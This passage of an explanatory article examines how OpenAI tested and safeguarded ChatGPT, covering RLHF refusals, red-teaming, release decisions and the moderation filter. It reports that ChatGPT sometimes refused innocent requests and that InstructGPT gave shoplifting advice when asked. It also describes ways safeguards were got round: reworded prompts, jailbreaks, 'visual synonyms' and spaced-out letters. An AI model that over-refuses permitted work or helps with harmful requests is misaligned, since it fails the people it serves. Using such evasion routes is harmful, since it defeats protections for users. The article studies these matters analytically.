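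In the March 2022 version of the paper, Ouyang and co-authors wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the version for the NeurIPS conference later that year, they wrote only "more often". In both versions, they thanked two colleagues for pointing out that the automatic grader had overstated the gains.

For toxicity, the researchers gave each model the openings of 5,000 sentences, many of them offensive, and had it write the rest. They scored the results with the Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. They ran the test with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite and respectful, and with an instruction to use "maximally biased and offensive language". These are the average scores for the largest models, where lower is better:

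| Instruction | GPT-3 | Trained on human examples only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the researchers asked it to be respectful. The paper's summary reports about 25% fewer toxic outputs in that case, although the average toxicity score was only 16% lower. Without that instruction, human raters also found no improvement. When the researchers asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's toxicity score was 40% higher than GPT-3's.

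The middle column suggests why. The model trained only to imitate human examples stayed fairly mild even when told to be offensive. The score jumped in the model that OpenAI had also trained with rankings, probably because labellers had rewarded doing what the user asked. But the milder model was not a simple solution, because raters liked its answers least and the researchers suspected that many of them were very short or broken.

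InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. The researchers used pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and measured how evenly each model divided its probability between them. An even split scores 1, and putting all the probability on one sentence scores 0. On pairs about gender and occupations, GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737. On a broader set about stereotypes, GPT-3 scored 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413.

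Asking InstructGPT to be respectful lowered both of its scores, which counts as more bias. But the test is crude because it penalises any strong preference, and the researchers noted that the model seemed more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotypes.

Labellers recorded whether an answer gave harmful advice or encouraged violence or self-harm, but these cases were too rare among the developers' prompts to show a reliable difference between models. Early in the project, labellers also marked answers as "potentially harmful", but OpenAI dropped that question because labellers had to guess how someone would use the text.

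### How ChatGPT learned to refuse

OpenAI told the labellers producing InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final tests, it told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what it "really" cared about.

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 failed to answer and produced more questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT gave a paragraph of shoplifting advice. The example shows how training a model to be helpful can make it more dangerous, though the researchers picked the prompt to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

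For ChatGPT, OpenAI changed its criteria for rating answers. Leike told Heaven that raters compared answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and lack of toxicity, and that the model was supposed to refuse when a user asked for something it should not do. If raters consistently rank a refusal above a harmful answer, the reward model learns to score such refusals higher, and training then makes ChatGPT more likely to produce them.

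OpenAI's written rules were for the raters, and it described them in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, a post from 16 February 2023. Some were specific, such as "do not complete requests for illegal content", and others were broad, such as avoiding a position on controversial topics. Staff met the raters every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance. OpenAI compared the whole process to training a dog, and said its models' behaviour was learned and "not programmed explicitly".

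OpenAI published part of the guidelines with that post. They were dated July 2022, according to Kopytoff (2023) in the Fortune article *‘I can’t answer that’*, and OpenAI revised them in December in light of the launch. OpenAI had therefore written down what ChatGPT should decline at least four months before releasing it. In the guidelines, OpenAI told raters that the chatbot should refuse requests for content that promotes hate or glorifies violence. The chatbot could argue for using more fossil fuels, but not for genocide or terrorism, where it should only describe arguments made by historical figures and movements.

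### Why a learned refusal is weaker than a rule

Training made ChatGPT more likely to refuse harmful requests but did not guarantee a refusal, as a rule in an ordinary program can by blocking a request every time its conditions are met. A language model assigns some probability to every possible next word and usually picks among the more likely ones, so a harmful answer remains possible. If a model refuses a certain kind of request 99% of the time, a million such requests will produce about 10,000 harmful answers. One person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one, assuming that each attempt is independent. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that ChatGPT's answers could change when a user reworded a prompt or tried it again.

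Training also covers only a sample of what people will ask. OpenAI said it could not predict every input and relied on the model to generalise from the examples that raters had judged. InstructGPT did not always generalise well. It sometimes accepted false premises, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was because few training prompts contained any. A model could likewise fail to refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar form, which is how users later got round ChatGPT's refusals.

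A rule can also take absolute priority, whereas a reward model combines everything into one number, so an answer can lose points for being harmful but gain them for being clear, thorough and responsive. Whether a refusal scores higher depends on how raters weighed these qualities in similar cases. The training changes how readily the model produces material it learned from its original training text but does not remove that material, and the penalty for drifting discourages large changes.

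Rules also have serious weaknesses. A program that blocks every message containing "overdose" will stop a worried parent from getting help and miss a user who spells the word differently. A learned tendency can extend to wording that nobody anticipated. For example, InstructGPT followed instructions in French although nearly all its training was in English. But the transfer was patchy. When asked for a story in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote one mostly in English. Nobody tested whether refusals carried over between languages, because InstructGPT had not learned to refuse.

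Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse innocent ones, as Ouyang and colleagues had warned. They thought developers should probably be able to adjust what a model refused, since a children's tutor and a tool for training toxicity detectors need different limits. ChatGPT's users had no such setting. By February 2023, OpenAI had acknowledged that ChatGPT was refusing some requests it shouldn't and failing to refuse some it should.

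OpenAI has since written rules addressed to the model itself. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists several, such as complying with the law and not providing information hazards, and the *Model Spec* (2025) consists largely of direct instructions. A model may still not follow a written rule. *SpecEval* (2025), a research project, checks whether models follow the rules their makers publish.

### Long answers and stock disclaimers

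Raters also rewarded habits that OpenAI had not asked for. ChatGPT was often wordy, which OpenAI attributed to over-optimisation and to trainers preferring longer answers because they looked more comprehensive. Over-optimisation means pushing a model so hard towards a high score that the score stops matching what people want. If longer answers usually score slightly higher, training makes answers longer even when a short one would do.

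The phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" arose in a similar way. Leike told Heaven that nobody had explicitly put it into the model, but raters ranked answers containing it highly. Agarwal added that raters had begun to favour what they considered good practice, such as not pretending to be something you are not. The disclaimer then appeared in answers where it was not useful.

InstructGPT had shown the same problem with hedging. When the researchers asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by telling labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and that the model had learned to hedge even when the answer was obvious.

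These quirks did little harm by themselves, but they came from the same process as the refusals. Raters judge the text they see, so training favours answers that look careful, and such answers can still be unsafe or false. This is one reason the training could not stop ChatGPT from making things up.

### What ChatGPT inherited

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with InstructGPT's method and some of its data. OpenAI had told the labellers who produced that data to put helpfulness first, so the data may have included examples of compliance with harmful requests. The effect was probably small, since only about 1% of the prompts for InstructGPT's example answers involved sensitive content. OpenAI did not say whether it had removed or rewritten any such examples before training ChatGPT.

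The measurements in the InstructGPT paper are harder to apply to ChatGPT. Every model in the paper was based on GPT-3, while ChatGPT was based on GPT-3.5 and had learned to refuse requests. ChatGPT could therefore have been much safer than InstructGPT. In the launch post, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". The InstructGPT results partly support this claim for untruthful outputs, but they show a reduction in toxicity only when the model was asked to be respectful.

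OpenAI published no safety figures for ChatGPT at launch, although it had run some evaluations. The public could not tell how often ChatGPT refused dangerous requests or harmless ones, or whether its toxicity and bias differed from InstructGPT's. OpenAI also did not disclose how many trainers worked on ChatGPT, how the company chose them or how often they agreed with each other.

Long conversations were another gap in the training, because a user might work up to a harmful request through a series of innocent ones. During InstructGPT's training, the model received one prompt, gave one answer and got one score. ChatGPT's trainers ranked replies within conversations, which was closer to real use, but they still compared one message at a time. The launch post did not describe any score for a whole conversation.

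Ouyang and colleagues called training "one tool in a broader safety ecosystem" and wrote that some uses, including medical diagnosis, called for great care or should be avoided entirely. They noted that a company offering a model through an API could restrict it to certain applications, watch for misuse, cut off abusers and limit how much text each customer generated. OpenAI could still do most of this with ChatGPT, but it could no longer approve each use in advance.

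## What was tested before release

OpenAI tested ChatGPT before releasing it, but most of the public evidence of this comes from one interview. In March 2023, four of the people who built the chatbot told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review how they had prepared it. The launch post did not mention any testers.

### What the staff described

Leike told Heaven that OpenAI did some extra red-teaming, in which "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". Outside groups also tried to break it, and trusted users with early access sent in feedback. Schulman said that "limited evaluations" before launch suggested ChatGPT was "a bit more factual and safe" than other models. The team worried most about fabrication.

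Someone trying to break a model can show that a harmful answer is possible, but not how often ordinary users will get one. In an evaluation, researchers give two models the same prompts and count the bad answers to see which model does better on those prompts. Early users show what people do with a product when nobody has asked them to attack it.

Leike probably did not mean "everybody" literally, since many employees did not notice the launch, according to the report that Willison quoted, though staff may have tested the model without knowing when it would come out. A company-wide session fits what Sutskever told Kahn, that safety was once one team's job and was now every team's responsibility. But most employees of an AI company are not experts in medicine, fraud or suicide prevention.

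Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that OpenAI had beta-tested the chatbot on "maybe 30 or 40 friends and family", who basically liked it but did not rave about it. It is unclear whether these were the same people as the trusted users in the early-access programme. Fedus told Heaven that the private beta had given the team confidence that people might enjoy the product, so the beta was at least partly a test of the product's appeal.

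Friends and family of the staff had little reason to abuse ChatGPT or embarrass the company, and they were less likely than strangers to probe the chatbot's politics. Schulman told Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would do that.

A group of 40 would also miss rare faults. For illustration, if each tester held ten conversations a day for 90 days, the group would hold 36,000. If one conversation in 100,000 went seriously wrong, there would be about a 70% chance that none of the testers would see it happen. They would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Red-teamers can find such a fault sooner because they target likely weak spots, but they still cannot tell how often it will occur in normal use.

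### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI appears never to have published a system card, which describes a model's known risks, the tests run on it and its safeguards, for ChatGPT or GPT-3.5. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists the system cards in which the company had disclosed details of red-teaming. It names cards for DALL·E 2, GPT-4, GPT-4's image-reading version, DALL·E 3, GPT-4o and o1, but none for ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 or InstructGPT.

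The same paper suggests what a developer might disclose about its testing: which versions people tested and when, the subjects they covered, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. OpenAI has given almost none of this for ChatGPT. The main gaps are:

- **The testers.** OpenAI has not said how many outsiders took part, who they were or what they knew about.
- **The time.** Nobody has said how many hours the staff or the outside groups spent.
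- **The version.** Schulman said that beta testers used earlier versions of the chatbot. It is not clear whether the red-teamers had the final model, or whether the moderation filter was running when they tried to break it.
- **The results.** OpenAI has not named the evaluations it used, given any scores or said how many harmful answers the red-teamers obtained.
- **The pass mark.** No one has described a result that would have delayed the launch.

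Schulman told Heaven that the team had used a rough standard. InstructGPT and other language models were already available, so the team thought ChatGPT "should be good to go" if it was better than those models on factuality and safety. The standard included no minimum level of safety and no required margin of improvement. A company that applies such a test to each new model can keep releasing models without deciding how safe they ought to be.

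The testing found problems. Agarwal said the model had produced "certain unwanted outputs", and Leike said OpenAI knew before the release that jailbreaking was possible. The company released the model anyway, so more testing might not have changed its decision, though it might have shown how common the faults were.

OpenAI also left some of the testing to the public. Its launch post asked for feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of", especially harmful answers that people got without trying to provoke them. OpenAI also ran a feedback contest based partly on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. Asking the public was a sensible way to find faults that staff had missed, but users had to encounter those faults before they could report them.

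### How OpenAI had tested its earlier models

Heaven reported that the team "did not do anything different" to prepare ChatGPT for release, because it thought the bar for previous models was high enough. Leike's extra red-teaming apparently added to the usual routine. How reassuring that routine was depends on what OpenAI had done for the earlier models.

OpenAI had done little testing of GPT-3 before its release. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI carried out "preliminary risk assessments" for GPT-3 and for Codex, a model that writes computer code. Academics were still examining GPT-3 for bias while vetted companies used it commercially. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) recounts that a journalist asked Agarwal in 2021 whether this approach made sense. She replied that OpenAI's strategy had been to do both "in parallel" and that "maybe that should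 change for future models".

InstructGPT had more testing. OpenAI said in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) that it had checked InstructGPT for "safety degradations", meaning ways in which the new model was less safe. Its researchers also measured toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and Ouyang and colleagues published the mixed results. Like GPT-3, InstructGPT began as a private beta.

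InstructGPT probably had no organised outside red team. Ahmad and colleagues dated OpenAI's external red-teaming to the launch of DALL·E 2 in April 2022, more than two months after InstructGPT became the default for developers. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) also gives DALL·E 2 as the early example. The first GPT-3.5 models reached developers in March 2022, and OpenAI has published even less about how it tested them.

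OpenAI acknowledged in the March 2022 post that existing test sets often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Some covered one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped many different harms under "toxicity". Some gave the model multiple-choice questions, which do not show how it will respond to open-ended prompts. OpenAI was developing its own measures of toxicity and its own programs to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It has not said whether it used them in ChatGPT's "limited evaluations".

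Testing was also only one of the protections around OpenAI's earlier models, which the company had released gradually to learn about problems "at small scale". A footnote to the post said that its lessons came from offering models through an API and were most relevant to companies doing the same, although some would apply to products sold directly to the public. OpenAI tested ChatGPT to its usual standard but did not release it gradually.

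### The comparison with DALL·E 2

Earlier in 2022, OpenAI had prepared its image generator, DALL·E 2, more cautiously and far more openly than ChatGPT. In February it invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in it, according to Vox. One of their main suggestions was to admit only trusted users at first, which OpenAI did. When Vox published its article, about 400 people had access, including employees, board members, academics and artists, and they could not use the images commercially.

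Red-teaming also led OpenAI to strengthen its defences against sexually explicit pictures before the release. Ahmad and colleagues reported that testers got round the defences by using "visual synonyms", which describe something that looks like a banned subject without naming it.

OpenAI published a system card with the release, and the *DALL·E 3 System Card* still refers to it. OpenAI's account of the risks included examples of the model's bias. Vox used the company's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants to illustrate an article criticising the system. The testing had not removed the bias, but outsiders could see it and argue about whether OpenAI should have released the model.

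OpenAI had some evidence about abuse before it gave more people access to DALL·E 2. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported on 18 May that users had made more than 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly had been flagged as possible violations, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those, or fewer than about 15 per 100,000 images downloaded or shared. This rate excludes violations that nobody noticed, but it gave OpenAI a rough idea of how much abuse to expect from a larger audience.

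| | DALL·E 2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Outside red-teamers | 23 researchers | "External groups", number unpublished |
| First users after release | About 400 chosen people | Anyone who opened an account |
| Growth in access | Up to 1,000 people a week at first | No stages |
| System card | Yes | None known |
| Published figures on early abuse | Yes | None |
| Known changes due to red-teaming | Stronger defences and limited access | None reported |

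OpenAI had good reasons to treat ChatGPT and DALL·E 2 differently. It had offered text models to developers for more than two years but had much less experience with image models. DALL·E 2 also let people make convincing pictures, including some that could harm someone who had never used the product.

But ChatGPT's public chat page was a new form of interaction, and Ahmad and colleagues wrote that outside red-teaming is particularly valuable when a system introduces one. Their example was inpainting, a DALL·E feature for changing part of a picture. By that standard, ChatGPT also deserved an outside red team, and it had one of some kind. The paper, which Agarwal co-wrote, came out two years after the launch, so it is not evidence that OpenAI broke a rule it had in 2022.

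OpenAI's caution with DALL·E 2 also had limits. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were keen to release it because they saw others catching up. A former employee told Kahn that OpenAI quickly dropped its restrictions after Midjourney and Stability AI released rival image generators. OpenAI replied that it widened access only after careful beta testing had given it confidence in its safety systems. Even if the former employee is right, OpenAI had still started with a few hundred users despite competitive pressure.

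### The argument that GPT-3.5 was "already safe enough"

Agarwal told Heaven that the team was comfortable releasing ChatGPT because they did not see it as "a completely new risk". GPT-3.5 was already in use, Agarwal said, "and we know that it's already safe enough". The unwanted answers that testers got from ChatGPT were all of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced, and ChatGPT had learned to refuse many bad requests.

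The argument is strongest for people determined to cause harm. OpenAI had ended its API waiting list a year earlier, so a spammer in a supported country could already sign up and type requests to a GPT-3.5 model, and a chat page gave that person little new.

The GPT-3.5 model that developers had used for most of 2022, text-davinci-002, was trained only to imitate good answers, without the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. This difference could matter because InstructGPT wrote more offensive text on request after reinforcement learning. Developers' experience with text-davinci-002 was useful evidence about ChatGPT, but it did not test ChatGPT itself.

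OpenAI's judgement that GPT-3.5 was safe also depended on the misuse it had noticed. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3. It had expected political disinformation to be a leading problem, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies. At first it limited the length of the model's answers because earlier influence campaigns had used long articles. It then learned from a pilot study that the limit had little effect on violations.

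Staff could fairly take this as a reason to release models and learn from their use. It was also a reason to be wary of predicting how the public would use ChatGPT, since OpenAI had guessed wrong about developers, whom it knew much better.

### Why a safer model could still cause more harm

Agarwal's argument compares one model with another. The amount of harm also depends on how many people use the model. The expected number of serious failures each day is

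$$F = pN$$

- $F$ is the expected number of serious failures a day.
- $p$ is the probability that a conversation ends in a serious failure, such as dangerous medical advice that someone follows.
- $N$ is the number of conversations a day.

These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published real ones. If one conversation in 100,000 ends in a serious failure, 10,000 conversations a day would produce one failure every ten days, and a single employee could look into each of them. Ten million conversations a day would produce 100 failures a day. If the new model is twice as safe, there would still be 50 a day. To get back to one every ten days, the failure rate would have to fall to one in 100 million.

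A large number of failures does not by itself show that OpenAI was wrong to release ChatGPT, because the benefits also grow with the audience. If a conversation does more good than harm on average, a thousand times as many conversations should do a thousand times as much good. But the people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed, and the number of staff available to deal with failures does not grow with the number of users.

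A new audience can also change the failure rate itself, even if the model stays the same. The overall rate is an average over everything people use the model for:

$$p = \sum_k s_k f_k$$

- $s_k$ is the share of conversations that are of type $k$, such as medical questions.
- $f_k$ is the failure rate for that type.
- $\sum_k$ means adding up the results for every type.

In another hypothetical case, medical questions make up 1% of conversations with an older model and go seriously wrong once in 1,000 times. Everything else goes wrong once in a million, so overall there are about 1.1 failures per 100,000 conversations. The company then releases a new model that halves both failure rates, but it opens the model to the public, and medical questions rise to 10% of conversations. The overall rate rises to about 5 failures per 100,000, more than four times the old rate, even though the new model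 is safer for every type of question.

An evaluation that gives both models the same prompts would miss this, because it keeps the mix of questions fixed. OpenAI had good reason to expect the mix to change. Developers had at least some idea of how language models worked, and many had tested a model's answers for their own product before showing them to customers. Someone who came to ChatGPT from a Twitter link might not know that language models can make things up.

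No outside developer confined the model to one subject, so a user could ask about symptoms, taxes or a friend's suicidal thoughts on the same web page. The training and the moderation filter had to work for all of these subjects.

The chat format probably also made people trust the answers more. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT was better at working out what a user meant and that people could get what they wanted "by going back and forth". Those qualities made it useful, but they also made it feel like talking to someone who understood the question, and readers can't tell from a fluent answer which parts are invented. Neither Schulman nor his colleagues described testing whether users believed false answers, although fabrication was the fault that worried them most.

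Agarwal also said in the same interview that the context in which people use a model "really matters", and that a search engine has to behave very differently from "a playful chatbot". She was talking about Google and Microsoft, whose chatbots had drawn criticism for factual mistakes. But people had used ChatGPT to look things up from its first day, so the same concern applied to it.

The team's approach was more reasonable for the audience it expected. If 100,000 people had each held one conversation a day, the illustrative failure rate would have produced one serious failure a day, which OpenAI could have investigated by hand. Many of those users would also have been developers and enthusiasts who already knew that language models make things up. For that audience, checking that ChatGPT was no worse than GPT-3.5 would have answered most of the important questions.

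OpenAI could have ensured such an audience by limiting the number of accounts, as it had for DALL·E 2, but that would have slowed feedback. Turley said on OpenAI's podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that the team was "adamant" about getting feedback and data as quickly as possible, and that he was glad it had not spent two more weeks training a better model. A limit of 100,000 accounts would still have admitted as many users as the most optimistic employee expected in the first week.

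## The moderation filter and the people who labelled its data

The moderation filter gave OpenAI a second chance to catch a harmful answer that ChatGPT should have refused to write. OpenAI had built it for developers to check text produced through its API. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced it as a free service on 10 August 2022 in *New and improved content moderation tooling*. Developers could submit a passage to find out whether it was sexual, hateful or violent, or promoted self-harm. The same eight people, including Agarwal, explained how they built the filter in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). OpenAI had therefore published accuracy figures for the filter more than three months before ChatGPT's launch, but had not done the same for the chatbot's refusals.

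### What the filter looked for

The filter had five broad categories. Three of them also had a separate score for the most severe cases.

- **Sexual content.** This covered erotic text, with a separate score for sexual content involving minors. Medical and sex education material did not count.
- **Hateful content.** This covered abuse aimed at people because of their group identity, with a separate score for threats and calls for violence. Quoting hateful words in order to comment on them did not count.
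- **Violence.** This covered threats and support for physical violence, with a separate score for extremely graphic descriptions.
- **Self-harm.** This covered graphic descriptions of self-harm and support for it.
- **Harassment.** This covered text that someone could use to torment a person in real life. OpenAI was still improving this category in August 2022 and had not yet offered it to developers.

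The team started with a small GPT model and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one for each score. Each score ran from 0 to 1, and whoever used the filter could choose the score that would trigger action.

These categories left out much of what OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to write. Shoplifting advice, which InstructGPT had given when asked, fits none of them. OpenAI's written rules also banned spam, malware and political campaigning, none of which the filter scored. ChatGPT's automatic protection against such requests came from its training.

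The filter could also misclassify text whose meaning depended on context. Markov and colleagues counted "I will kill you" as violence, although they recognised it might be harmless in a novel. They had designed the categories around data largely from an American context.

### How OpenAI found its training examples

A filter learns from examples that people have labelled, but examples of the worst content are rare. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats, or about four and two prompts in every 10,000.

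OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of a model helps to choose what people should label next. It repeated these steps:

1. It took a large random sample of text from its developers' traffic and masked personal information.
2. It ran the latest version of the filter on the sample.
3. It chose a smaller batch in three ways. Some passages it picked at random, some because they had high scores, and some because their scores were close to 0.5, where the filter was least certain.
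4. People labelled the batch, and OpenAI trained a new version of the filter on the larger collection.

To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled examples and ran three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 passages and chose about 2,000 to label. About 40% of the passages chosen by active learning fell into at least one unwanted category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For self-harm the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%. After three rounds, active learning produced a more accurate filter in every category than random selection did.

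The team initially struggled to find public examples of self-harm and graphic violence, so it used GPT-3 to write some. In one prompt, it requested a forum post about a friend who had cut herself, with a few spelling errors and without the phrase "self-harm". When a category was still short of examples, the team prompted GPT-3 with real ones to generate more, then sent the results to labellers.

They also used synthetic text to correct a bias. An early version of the filter had classified the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The researchers wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. This trained the filter not to treat a sentence as hateful just because it contained a group's name or an insult. Adding 69,000 of these examples raised the filter's accuracy score for hateful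 content from 0.417 to 0.551. But adding a large quantity of unchecked machine-written examples made the filter worse.

The labels were often matters of judgement. OpenAI held regular sessions with the labellers to settle unclear cases and audited their work one category at a time. It also trained two models on separate halves of the data and had each score the other half. OpenAI marked examples as suspect where a model disagreed with the human label, and checked a sample of them.

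### How accurate it was

A filter's precision is the share of flagged passages that break the rules, and its recall is the share of rule-breaking passages that it flags. Lowering the score needed for a flag raises recall but usually reduces precision.

Markov and colleagues summarised the trade-off with the area under the precision-recall curve. This figure averages precision over all levels of recall, so it is not the percentage of correct answers. A perfect filter gets 1, while one that guesses at random gets roughly the share of rule-breaking passages in the test, which may be well under 0.01.

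The first column of results below comes from a public test set. Its file name in OpenAI's *Evaluation dataset for the paper "A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection"* (2022) suggests that it contained 1,680 passages. The second column shows how a research version of the filter, trained on public, synthetic and real user text, performed on developers' traffic.

| Category | Public test set | Developers' traffic |
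|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Hateful | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Hateful, with threats | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Violence | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Graphic violence | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Harassment | 0.62 | 0.48 |

The filter was very good at detecting sexual content and much weaker on harassment and graphic violence. The self-harm result is worrying because the score was considerably lower on real traffic than on the public test. A score of 0.63 is far better than chance for something so rare, but OpenAI would still have had to miss many cases, accept many false alarms, or do some of both.

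On the public test set, the filter beat the Perspective API, the toxicity detector OpenAI had used to test InstructGPT. On a set of comments labelled to suit Perspective, the filter did worse on four of the five types of comment that both could score. The researchers concluded that a filter should be trained on the same categories used to evaluate it.

They were frank about several other faults:

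- **Disguised words.** The filter handled typing errors and deliberate misspellings poorly. When someone put spaces between the letters of an offensive word, the filter sometimes relied on only the last few letters.
- **Words for groups of people.** The word "gay" could raise the score for hate, and "her" could raise the score for sexual content. Such a filter can wrongly flag the people it should protect when they write about themselves.
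- **Other languages.** Only about 5% of the training examples were not in English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the filter on them.

Neglecting other languages made sense for a developer service whose traffic was overwhelmingly English, but less so for a website open to the public in many countries.

Filters also often do badly on text unlike their training data. One version, trained only on public data, scored 0.06 for detecting self-harm in developers' traffic. The score rose to 0.62 after the researchers added synthetic examples and labelled text from those developers. The developers' prompts were usually long and often contained worked examples, while ChatGPT users typed questions and follow-ups. OpenAI had some conversations from its beta testers, but it does not appear to have published any measurement of how the filter performed on ChatGPT's traffic.

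### What it did inside ChatGPT

In the launch post, OpenAI wrote that it was using the filter "to warn or block certain types of unsafe content". It warned that the filter could miss harmful text (false negatives) and flag harmless text (false positives). Users could report both kinds of error through the chat page.

A warning may stop somewho strays into a forbidden subject by accident, but someone who wants the harmful text can ignore it. A block withholds the text, so a mistaken block does more harm than a mistaken warning, for instance when a person asking for help with self-harm gets no answer. OpenAI did not say in the post which categories led to a block or how high a score had to be to trigger one.

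Cost was one reason to use a small filter. In *Breakthrough AI tools still rely on old-school moderation techniques* (Albergotti, 2022), Kevin Guo, chief executive of the moderation company Hive, said that moderating with generative AI would cost about 100 times as much as Hive's existing tools, for which it charged about 25 cents per 1,000 items. Guo was selling the cheaper method, but Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research also told Albergotti that large language models were still too expensive for moderation and too poor at catching banned content.

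Albergotti reported on 14 December 2022, two weeks after the launch, that OpenAI also used both internal and external people to monitor content. His source was one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The report does not establish how many people did the work or whether they read flagged messages as they arrived.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Even an accurate filter can produce more false alarms than correct flags when most messages are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that people send a million messages a day and 0.5% of them break the rules. If the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 4,500 messages correctly and 9,950 wrongly.

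| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 14,450 flags are right, or 31%. The general formula is

$$P = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

- $P$ is the precision, the share of flags that are right.
- $b$ is the share of all messages that break the rules, here 0.005.
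- $r$ is the recall, here 0.9.
- $f$ is the share of harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags, here 0.01.

The result depends heavily on $b$. If 3.4% of messages broke the rules, as in OpenAI's random sample of developers' traffic, 76% of the flags would be correct. OpenAI found self-harm content in only 0.04% of user prompts. At that rate, in a million messages, the same filter would catch 360 self-harm messages, miss 40 and raise 9,996 false alarms, so about one flag in 29 would be correct.

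OpenAI could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before flagging a message, but the filter would miss more harmful messages. Suppose that 0.5% of messages break the rules, and that the higher threshold catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 0.2% of the rest. False alarms fall from 9,950 to 1,990 a day, and 64% of flags are correct, but the filter misses 1,500 harmful messages a day instead of 500.

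How much this matters depends on what happens after a message is flagged. If the user only sees a warning, about one in 100 harmless messages gets one unnecessarily, which most users can tolerate. If OpenAI automatically closed accounts based on the same flags, it would punish more innocent users than guilty ones. Having people check each flag would prevent that, if OpenAI had enough staff to read more than 14,000 flagged messages a day.

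### Later filters

OpenAI still runs a separate filter but has replaced the model behind it. By August 2023 it was turning to its large language models for moderation, the approach Guo had thought too expensive. Lilian Weng, one of the original filter's creators, told Semafor in *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator?* that OpenAI could not build a completely "bullet-proof" system from the beginning.

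A later version of the Moderation API uses a model built on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, the model checks images as well as text and is more accurate than the previous one, especially in languages other than English. OpenAI also calibrated the scores, so that about 80% of passages scoring 0.8 in a category should belong in it.

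OpenAI's 2026 developer guide shows how to get moderation scores for both a prompt and GPT-6.2 Astra's reply in a single request. The model still writes the reply, and the developer has to check the scores before showing it to anyone.

ChatGPT still warns users or blocks prompts, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The company can also stop people from sharing a flagged chat, and it bans accounts in a few extreme cases. Automated systems and trained staff review user reports. On another help page, *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?*, OpenAI accepts that its caution causes some false positives.

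In 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies had reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

### The labelling contract in Kenya

People had to read and label descriptions of abuse before the filter could recognise them. In a TIME investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) found that some of these people worked in Kenya for Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco. OpenAI began sending Sama text in November 2021. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who spoke anonymously.

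OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT. Markov and colleagues thanked their data workers but did not name the companies that employed them, so it is unclear how much of the filter's training data came from Kenya.

OpenAI and Sama signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen workers in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The passages ranged from 100 words to well over 1,000, and some described child abuse, torture or suicide in detail.

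The work also required difficult judgements. One story began with a rape, but the victim's consent later became ambiguous. In March 2022 a worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contained no reply.

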